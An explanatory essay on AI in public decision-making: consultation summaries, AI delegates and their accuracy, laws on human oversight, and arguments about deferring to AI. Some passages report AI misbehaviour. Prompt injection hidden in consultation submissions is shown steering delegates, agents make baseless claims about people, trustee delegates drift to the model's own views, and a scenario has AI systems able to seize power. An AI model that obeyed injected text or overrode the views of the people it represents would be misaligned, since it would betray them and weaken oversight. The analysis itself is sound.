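Each sentence of the summary should link to the answers behind it, so that readers can spot claims that nobody made. Links don't show which answers were left out, so someone independent should also pick 30 answers at random and check whether the summary covers each one. If the summary had left out a tenth of all answers, this check would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The ministry should also generate the summary again with the answers in a different order. If the main message changes, it came partly from the software.

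Participants then need the power to reject the summary. Ranking four AI-written statements lets people choose the best one, but not say that all of them miss the point. The ministry could add "none of these" to the ballot and commit to starting again if that option wins. It should also look at each group's votes separately, as Polis does. If 70% of participants accept the summary but only 10% of those from coal towns do, the participants from coal towns should be able to add a statement in their own words, which the AI system may not edit.

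The effect on the decision is the hardest to establish, because the ministry can always claim that it listened. Before the consultation begins, the ministry could give an outside auditor its draft strategy and a list of the public answers that would lead it to change the draft. It might write, for example, that it would cancel a gas terminal if most people would pay 5% more to avoid depending on imports. If it can't think of any such answer, it has no reason to hold the consultation. Afterwards, the auditor would publish the draft next to the final strategy, and the ministry would have to explain each difference, as well as any case in which the public gave an answer on the list and the strategy stayed the same.

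## Could AI delegates speak for people who cannot keep up?

Even in a well-run consultation, only people who have time take part. A nurse who works nights may care a lot about gas imports but never answer the energy ministry's questions. An AI delegate could argue or vote in the nurse's place.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would read every bill and vote according to its owner's preferences. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy practical. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a smaller version that already exists, a public platform where AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate when that person can't be there.

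### From an interview to a vote

Building a delegate takes four steps, shown here for the nurse.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The nurse gives a long interview or fills in a survey | Gas imports never come up |
| Model | A language model receives the record and an instruction to answer as the nurse would | The model fills gaps with what nurses of that age usually think |
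| Prediction | The model predicts that the nurse would pay 5% more to import less gas | The prediction is little better than a guess |
| Action | The delegate votes, or writes an objection to a draft | The vote counts the same whether the prediction was a guess or nearly certain |

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write critiques in place of people in an AI-mediated discussion like those of the Habermas Machine. In their view, a delegate need not copy a person's words, as long as the discussion ends as well for that person as if they had taken part. By this standard, the trained models did about as well as the people they replaced, but this result relies on another model's estimates of how satisfied each person would be.

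A delegate can also do well on an outcome test because the person it represents has little effect on the outcome. When a model replaced only one participant, the group's final statement stayed about as close to the original statement whether or not the model had been trained. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques.

### How accurate are the predictions?

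The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then used this material to predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its predictions matched the person's answers 72.8% of the time, while always picking the most popular answer would have matched 59.3% of the time.

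The participants themselves gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, which was the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. That ratio is now about 92%.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from digital twins, language models given detailed information about a real person. The study used twins of people in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. On average, the twins were no more accurate than models given only basic facts such as age, income and party.

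*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well models could predict people's policy choices. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 election, 267 people chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on data from half of these people predicted the choices of the rest from their demographic details and political leanings.

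| Test | Measure | Delegate's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Same answer as the person | 72.8% | 60.4% from demographic facts alone |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness to the person's answer on a scale | 74.8% | 74.6% from demographic facts alone, 62.9% from random answers |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Same choice between two policies | About 69% to 77% for the four best-known results | 50% from guessing |

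The scores in the table aren't comparable with one another. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person says 5 scores 83% on the closeness measure but would be wrong under the other two measures. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers is a better guide to whether the twins could tell people apart, and it averaged only 0.2.

Park and colleagues may have got better results because they used a later model and asked about the kinds of attitudes their interviews and surveys had explored. But in five economic games played for real money, the agents with the most information predicted people's choices no better than a guess that everyone would make the average choice. A vote on who should pay for a new power grid may have more in common with those games than with an attitude survey.

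### How accurate delegates can reverse a vote

A delegate's average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a vote will produce the right result. Suppose 52% of an electorate support a new gas terminal and 48% oppose it, and delegates cast all the votes.

| Supporters misread | Opponents misread | Average accuracy | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 85% | 51.4% |
| 16.5% | 13.5% | 84.9% | 49.9% |
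| 20% | 10% | 84.8% | 46.4% |

In the first row, delegates correctly count 85% of the supporters (44.2% of the electorate) and mistake 15% of the opponents for supporters (7.2%), so the terminal still wins with 51.4%. In the last row, the corresponding shares are 41.6% and 4.8%, so the terminal loses with 46.4%, although average accuracy has barely changed. A difference of three percentage points between the two error rates is enough to reverse the result.

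Errors that are equally common among both sides' voters shrink the majority's lead but don't favour either side. In a town of 1,000 voters, they would still produce the wrong winner by chance about one time in ten. In a country of millions, chance would almost never change the winner, but errors that are more common on one side would matter just as much as in the town.

Real delegates do predict some groups less accurately than others. All six models that Gudiño-Rosero tested predicted liberals better than conservatives, and people with a college education better than those without. Park and colleagues gave their agents full interviews and surveys, and still found a gap of 5.2 points between the ideological groups the agents predicted best and worst. People's own consistency varied by the same amount. Supporters and opponents of a gas terminal aren't the same as ideological groups, but they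 could overlap closely with them if the question divides left from right.

A ministry that knew the error rates could correct for them. In the last row, it would subtract 10%, the share of opponents misread as supporters, from 46.4%, then divide by 70%, which is 100% minus both error rates. The result is the true 52%. But the ministry can learn the error rates only by asking some people directly, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) advises counting those people as part of the cost.

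An ordinary poll needs about 2,400 people to distinguish 52% from 50% by the usual statistical standards. Delegates as accurate as those in the table could cut that number by about half. Twins whose answers correlate at 0.2 with people's would cut it by only about 4%.

### Predicting a change of mind

A delegate could predict what the nurse thinks today, or what the nurse would think after studying the question and hearing other people's arguments. Deliberative polls measure the difference by surveying a random sample of people, giving them balanced information and time for discussion, then surveying them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls to judge AI's influence on opinions, notes that average opinions often change substantially between the two surveys.

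In 2017, a South Korean deliberative poll asked whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Of the panel members who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to finish them, compared with 59.3% after they received information and 59.2% after a three-day session. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these results with six language models, using 498 agents based on people who had answered the poll's first survey.

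Initial support among the agents ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After discussion in groups of six, most agents from each of the six models favoured abandoning the reactors. Agents that never saw anyone else's arguments finished with similar results, so deliberation didn't cause most of the change. The agents were less likely to accept an argument labelled as another participant's than the same argument with no label. When it was labelled as their own earlier statement, more than 80% switched sides to agree with it.

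This was a hard test for the agents, because each was given only five facts about its person and the real session included experts and moderators. Longer interviews would probably make the agents' starting opinions more accurate, but they may not correct how those opinions change. In experiments, the typical effect of a treatment on even Park and colleagues' best-informed agents was 4.9 times as large as its effect on people.

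Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to find arguments instead. Their agents produced varied reasons on both sides, which an energy ministry could give to a real citizens' panel. The ministry would still need to check for missing views, because the study did not measure whether the agents covered the arguments people would make.

A developer could also skip the prediction and have the delegate judge what would be best for the nurse. Political theorists call a representative who does this a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 100 invented American voters. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default position 63% of the time when it predicted how these voters would vote, and 83% of the time when it judged their long-term interests. Averaged across four models, support for more immigration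 rose from 59% with prediction to 92% with the trustee approach.

On questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to limit carbon emissions, trustees moved towards the experts' view. That could help someone with no time to read the evidence. But the models' default positions matched the experts' view on all of those questions, so a tendency to move towards the defaults could explain both results. If one model acted as trustee for a whole country, its default position on immigration could replace the views of millions of people.

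### Making sure that sizeable groups are represented

Delegates can have a smaller role, in which people state their own opinions and a model predicts how they would rate proposals they haven't seen. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to summarise many opinions in a short list of statements. Social choice theory normally assumes a fixed list of options, but a language model can write new ones.

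Their method puts two kinds of query to the model:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query asks for the statement that would be most acceptable to a chosen number of people within a group. If the number is 200, the model looks for the statement whose 200th-highest rating is as high as possible.

Suppose 1,000 residents give their views on a wind farm and the council wants five statements, each representing 200 people. The method finds the statement that best suits a group of 200 residents, assigns it to the 200 who would rate it highest, and repeats the process with the remaining residents.

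| Residents' view | Number | Statements of their own | People left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | 550 | 2 | 150 |
| Don't build it | 250 | 1 | 50 |
| Build it only if the town owns a share | 200 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining 200 people, 150 supporters and 50 opponents, share the fifth statement. It may be vague because it has to express common ground between the two groups. But the council will also read a clear statement of the opponents' objection, which a single summary could have left out.

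Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model answers every query perfectly, this method makes a guarantee about any group of at least 200 residents who would all rate some possible statement highly, say 4 out of 5 or more. At least one of them must be matched to a statement they would rate that highly. Because this applies to every such group of 200, at most 199 people who share a view can be left with something worse. At least 51 of the 250 opponents must therefore be well represented. If there were only 150 opponents, the guarantee wouldn't cover them, and the council would need a longer list to protect them.

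A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), calculates how much real models' mistakes weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, and a generated statement can fall short of the best one by up to δ, no method can guarantee that a group's shortfall stays below 2β + δ. If both errors can be as large as half a point, a group could miss out on a statement that its members would rate 1.5 points higher.

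In a trial on American abortion policy, the method turned 100 people's opinions into five statements. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one. Of this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The method describes disagreement but doesn't settle it, so the council would still have to decide whether to build the wind farm.

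### When everyone has their own agent

Delegates that share a budget or negotiate a plan have to agree with one another, unlike delegates that vote. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this on everyday tasks in 77 scenarios. It compared a coordinator, which was a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

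| Shared task | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging software fixes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic, with details arriving over several calls | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

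In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Other users' agents nearly always received the request, but often placed the order before reading it. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, an agent also made a claim about a person that it had no basis for.

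Larger teams had a different problem with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. If sixteen ministries each sent a delegate to negotiate the national budget, most of the delegates might also contribute nothing.

Better instructions solved some of these problems. In the clinic, telling Opus 5 agents to insist on same-day bookings and act on information from other callers raised the teams' success to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3% across all clinic scenarios. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

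But deciding what a lead agent should value in a national budget is much harder. The researchers set the scores for the computing jobs, whereas ministries disagree about how much a hospital is worth compared with a power station. A lead or coordinator that settled this disagreement would be setting the country's priorities, even if every ministry still had its own delegate.

### Is a delegate better than no voice at all?

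The case for AI delegates is strongest when people would otherwise not take part. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 residents vote on a new park, and 45% of them support it. Of the 600 who don't vote, 60% support it, so the proposal fails even though 54% of residents want the park. If delegates voted for the absent residents and were right 75% of the time for both supporters and opponents, total support would be 51% and the proposal would pass.

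Some simulations support this argument. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model of repeated votes on local spending, in which delegates for absent voters produced results close to those of full turnout and satisfied minorities more often. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI representation was fairer under proportional voting rules, especially for people likely to abstain. A council could therefore reduce the damage from biased delegates by using proportional rules, though this helps when it is funding several projects, not when it is deciding one yes-or-no question.

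Delegates could also stop people from changing their minds. A delegate built from a January interview would have no record of the nurse's brother losing his job at a coal plant in March. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question on how much it matters that an agent changes its position only when the person it represents would. Meeting that standard would require regular contact with the nurse, whose lack of time was the reason for having a delegate.

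Accountability has the same difficulty. Voters can question an elected representative and vote them out, but an AI delegate has no career to lose. The nurse could replace it after a bad vote, but would first have to notice the vote. Jarrett and colleagues say they built their representatives to simulate discussions and don't advocate using them to replace human accountability. Some people would also rather decide for themselves, however accurate their delegates were.

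Manipulation could affect many delegates at once. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in ordinary text, such as an opinion submitted to a consultation. The attacks' success depended on the balance of opinion and the rhetoric they used. A lobbyist trying to overturn a 52–48 majority would normally have to persuade more than 2% of the electorate, but if every delegate ran on the same model, one well-written paragraph in a bill might be enough.

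A government could limit these risks by letting delegates settle only lopsided questions. If delegates misread no more than 20% of the people on either side, they can't pick the wrong winner when predicted support is below 40% or above 60%. Anything closer would go to a real vote. To check that delegates stay within the 20% limit, the government would need to regularly ask random samples of people how they would have voted. It would have to check each kind of question separately, because a delegate that predicts the nurse's views on parks may still misread the nurse's views on gas.

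## What does the law require of the person who decides?

The law usually makes a particular person or body responsible for a government decision, however the government gathers people's views. Some laws also set conditions on how that person uses an AI system's advice, and these differ in what the person must know, be able to do and have time for. Most of the conditions arose from concerns about automated decisions on credit, jobs and benefits.

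### Supervision under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess who qualifies for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

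Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They also see a mismatch between the causes of the bias and the people responsible for preventing it. Article 14 mainly binds the developer, but an official's workload and deadlines depend on the employer. A developer's on-screen warning about the bias would do little for an official with two minutes to read a case. Under Article 26, employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

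The strictest rule is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

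### "Meaningful human involvement"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

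Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations may be tempted to have somebody sign the computer's decision. In 2018, European regulators advised that a token gesture would not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

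Britain had the same article until 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can decide, with Parliament's approval, which cases qualify. A future government could therefore declare that a quick approval is enough.

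The intelligence services have a weaker test. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have objected to it, even if that officer never read the file.

For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, applies a stricter test. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Reviewers must also understand the system's logic and risks and consider the relevant data, according to the summary of the ICO's draft guidance in *Automated decision making*, by the law firm Burges Salmon. In its advice on council decisions,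 LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) adds that review should be timely. However, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that British law on AI is "patchy and confused". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee does not consider the "mere presence" of a person in the loop enough. In the committee's view, reviewers need enough information and independence to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission and time to act on that view.

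The committee's proposals also go beyond individual decisions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on very powerful ones that could cause grave and widespread harm, including by evading human control. These are only recommendations. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

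Two American states have recently written their own rules for employers. From July 2027, a California employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a person corroborate the system's output, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). But a person who looks only at the system's own productivity figures may confirm its mistakes.

Colorado's hiring rules, which take effect in January 2027, shift the burden of proof to the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that the state presumes a score or ranking materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. To rebut that presumption, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree with the score or ranking.

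### The Tameside duty to inquire

Under the British safeguards, a claimant loses the new rights to comment on a decision and contest it once an official is meaningfully involved, even if the AI's advice largely determined the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks to an older rule of public law to fill this gap.

The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the education secretary, who lacked adequate grounds for finding that the council was acting unreasonably. Under the test from that case, decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer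 it. Huq argues that an official who adopts an AI system's recommendation still has this duty.

In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) had similarly argued that relying too much on a system's prompt could mean an official hasn't learned the relevant facts or has surrendered a discretion the law gave them. At the time, courts had not applied these principles to automation bias, and claimants would also need evidence about the particular official. The paper also describes three Dutch experiments, with 2,854 participants in total, in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

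In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) suggested that a decision made with AI could be lawful if the official can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. He said courts should also examine whether the official considered how accurate the system is in live use and which important factors it leaves out. A lecture doesn't bind any court, but the older cases behind it carry weight. In 1970, for example, a court overturned a housing minister's refusal to allow a gravel pit because the minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

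The duty leaves busy officials some room, because public bodies choose how much to inquire and courts intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had inquired enough.

| Legal text | What the person must know | What they must be able to do | Time for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, how to read its output, the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or stop it | No minimum |
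| EU GDPR, Article 22, as regulators interpret it | The relevant data | Change the decision | No minimum |
| UK data rules, in the ICO's draft guidance | The system's logic and risks, and the data behind the decision | Change the outcome before it takes effect | No fixed minimum, but a real review every time |
| Colorado hiring rules | Other material on the candidate helps the employer's case | Disagree with the score | Counts as evidence |
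| Tameside duty | Enough to answer the right question | Reach their own decision | Enough for reasonable inquiries |

### An official with 200 decisions a day

Suppose an AI system ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be valid and recommends paying or refusing each one. An official approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Working without a break, the official has two minutes and 24 seconds for each, enough to read about 600 words. The official has the legal power to reject any recommendation but doesn't have time to read a ten-page file.

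The official could instead spend one minute on each of 190 simple claims and 29 minutes on each of the ten hardest. That would be a much better use of the day, but somebody has to pick the ten. If the AI system picks them, the official will miss the claims it misclassifies as simple. Since the ICO's draft guidance requires meaningful involvement every time, careful review of the ten wouldn't meet that requirement for the other 190.

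The department's records would help show whether the official has any influence. At 200 decisions a day, the official makes 4,000 in 20 working days. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the official should change about 80 of its recommendations over that period. An official who changed only two would have trouble showing real influence.

If the decisions count as solely automated, British law treats them differently depending on the data they use. For a benefit based on income, the department would have to provide the four safeguards, which might leave claimants better off than a hurried official's approval would. A disability benefit involves health data, so the decisions would be unlawful unless the department had either the claimant's explicit consent or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest. The Tameside duty applies in every case, and claimants can usually appeal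 to a tribunal.

In an EU country, Article 14 would not forbid 200 approvals a day even once it applies. The SCHUFA ruling could be a bigger obstacle, because a court might treat the ranking itself as the decision if the official draws strongly on it.

### A cabinet with an AI-written industrial strategy

Suppose a cabinet adopts a 200-page industrial strategy that an AI system wrote. The strategy backs battery factories over shipyards and will direct billions in subsidies for 20 years.

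Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement don't apply, because the strategy doesn't decide anything about an identifiable person. Writing a strategy isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses either, so the AI Act wouldn't require anyone in the cabinet to be able to interpret the system's output. The benefits official would face more detailed requirements when deciding one week's payment than the cabinet would when setting a strategy for the country's industries. The politicians asking for new law also focus on decisions about individuals. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, says the aim is to make sure that "you, as an individual" know when AI is used in decisions that affect you.

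The law also applies to decisions about strategy. The Tameside case was about how to organise a town's schools. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the same duty as a way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their policies work across a whole system. In July 2022, the High Court found the British government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister who approved it had not seen how much each policy was expected to cut emissions. The same reasoning would apply if an AI system had written the minister's briefing.

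That ruling depended on the Climate Change Act, which sets legally binding carbon budgets. No such statute usually governs an industrial strategy, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a government's economic priorities. Claimants might have to wait to sue until ministers use a specific legal power, such as one to grant a subsidy.

Equality law can require ministers to consider the effects of a decision themselves. In 2013, the Court of Appeal overturned a decision to close a fund that helped disabled people live independently, because there was too little evidence that the minister had personally considered the effect on them. It was not enough that officials understood it. The government then considered the question again and closed the fund.

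If the cabinet consulted the public, it must also conscientiously consider the responses. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons advise that ministers needn't read thousands of responses themselves, but an AI-generated summary must be fair and make the most important points prominent enough.

In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railway wagon leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and had not read the agreement. Delaware soon allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgement, so a board that automatically adopted its AI system's strategies would be taking a legal risk.

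These rules test how well informed the decision-makers were and whether they applied their own minds, not whether a cabinet with different aims would have adopted a different strategy. Ministers could read an excellent AI-written briefing, ask sensible questions and lawfully approve the battery factories, even if the system never showed them the option they would have liked best. A court would find it hard to blame them for that omission unless something had alerted them to it.

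### Weapons and nuclear war

Military policy covers much graver decisions in vaguer language. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. American officials have said that a person need not control each shot, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

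Under the directive, much of the human judgement comes before a weapon is used. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a ship from a barrage of missiles too fast for its crew to respond to. But the directive only covers weapons, so an AI system that recommends invading a country and drafts the plan could fall outside it.

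On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, and the leaders did not define human control or agree on how either country could verify it.

The following month, Congress put a related principle into American law, declaring a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. That policy covers the steps after the president decides. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had also covered the steps before the decision, by promising to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" it.

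Suppose an AI system wrongly identifies a missile attack, rules out a computer fault and gives the president two options, both of them nuclear strikes. A president who chooses one and gives the order has kept control in the narrow sense of the Lima statement. The promise in the 2022 review would also require people to be involved in checking the radar data and preparing the options, because it includes the word "informing". Even then, those people would need enough time and independent evidence to reach a different view from the system's.

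### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green thinks many rules of this kind do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they often give people a job the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies can also make flawed systems look safe. A benefits department might defend a badly designed ranking by pointing out that an official approves every decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong.

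In *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, Guillaud (2026) retells an experience the legal scholar Antonio Aloisi had at an airport. An airline's algorithm had sold too many tickets, and staff gave the two remaining seats to the first two people on the waiting list without considering anyone's circumstances. There was a person in the loop, but only to announce the result. Aloisi argues that regulators and auditors like human oversight because it is much easier to confirm that somebody is in charge than to show that a system doesn't discriminate.

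People are useful for more than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that they can answer for a decision, which an AI system can't do in law, and that they can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Someone who can't find the flaw in a forecast may still see that a claimant missed an appointment because of a funeral.

The strength of this reply depends on how much time and power the person has. Making an official who makes 200 decisions a day answerable for them would mostly mean blaming someone who had no time to do the job. Cabinet ministers, however, can ask for more time, commission a rival analysis or reject the strategy, and voters can remove them. The accountability argument is therefore strongest for strategic decisions, where people may be least able to find an AI system's mistakes.

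It also doesn't address much of Green's criticism, because holding a minister responsible for a flawed system doesn't fix the system. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review. Colorado's presumption is a small step in that direction, since the employer has to prove that the recruiter's review was real.

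A benefits department could produce such evidence by planting 40 wrong recommendations among the month's 4,000 and publishing how many the official caught. It would correct the ones the official missed before they reached anyone. If the official caught only four, the department would have to reduce the workload or stop presenting the official as a safeguard. An industrial strategy can't be tested this way because it has no known right answer, but a cabinet could publish the aims and preferred options it wrote down before seeing the AI system's draft. Parliament could then ask what had changed and why.

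## Why keep people involved if they make decisions worse?

A cabinet can publish its aims, study the evidence and argue for a month, and still choose a worse climate strategy than the one its AI system recommended. Suppose the system reliably made better decisions by people's own standards, bringing more of the prosperity, safety and fairness they want. Ministers who insisted on deciding would keep their authority, but whenever they overruled the system, the public would on average get less of what it wanted.

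### The case for stepping aside

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compares high-stakes decisions to a chess game on which thousands of lives depend. Relying on a careful human player would be deeply irresponsible, because computers play better. He expects that AI systems will eventually advise on almost all important decisions, and that people who ignore their advice will lose power to those who take it.

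Cosmos Institute's essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* gives four arguments for deferring to AI, though it ultimately rejects deference. People care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones, and they neglect people not yet born. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. They struggle to coordinate on problems that nobody can solve alone. These first three weaknesses describe much of the history of climate policy. People also act against their own goals, for example by drinking too much.

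A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* adds that, in the long term, people cannot be trusted to make responsible decisions about weapons of mass destruction. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to a 78% chance over 300 years.

The AI Futures Project, which published that draft, expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to trust AI systems too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. It also expects them to hand over decisions too late, keeping a person in the loop long after that person mostly gets in the way. This could lead to a "worst of both worlds" period, in which AI systems could seize power but lacked the authority to solve problems they could handle much better than people.

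The project says it is not confident about this, because even honest, obedient AI systems might have different goals from people's, in which case delay could be sensible. Another commenter thinks handing all decisions to AI systems would probably go well only if the systems were wise about open-ended questions whose answers are extremely hard to check, were trying to answer them well, and were not seeking power for themselves.

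Someone can expect leaders to act too late without urging them to hurry. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo describes a plan to replace the current race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development.

Cotton-Barratt's view gives another reason to wait. He expects good advice on unprecedented situations, including how to choose a strategy in a changing world, to be among the hardest things to automate. Until AI can provide it, human competence could matter more than ever. He thinks that even after that, people might remain almost solely responsible for deciding what they ultimately value.

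### When AI deserves deference

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than you to find out the truth about a subject, as a doctor is compared with a patient. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities and asks whether their answers should replace your own reasons or only be added to them. The argument for replacement is that if an adviser is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making the answer worse. Someone who weighed both opinions perfectly would lose nothing by including their own, but the experiments on people and AI suggest that few people can weigh them that well.

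Lange still thinks replacement is too risky. People may assume that the system has already considered everything they know. They may not notice that a system which shapes what they read has misled them. They can also end up with an answer but no reasons for it. He would have people defer by default but reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself.
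- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The person knows something that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Most of the time, someone following this rule would act just like someone who always deferred, but they must stay alert for exceptions and know enough to recognise them. The first exception arises almost immediately in a climate strategy. A system may have an excellent record of forecasting emissions, but nobody has validated its judgement of how much today's taxpayers should sacrifice for people born in 2100. Lange himself expects few current systems to qualify easily as authorities.

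### People as evidence of what they value

An AI system can decide by people's standards only if it learns those standards from people. If a climate strategy gives too little weight to fuel bills, a complaint from someone who can't heat their home is evidence of the mistake.

This is a good reason to ask people what they want, but a weaker reason to let them decide. A surgeon asks what a patient hopes to be able to do after an operation, but doesn't ask the patient to perform it. A system that could predict people's values perfectly wouldn't even need to ask, though the tests of AI delegates showed that this is still some way off.

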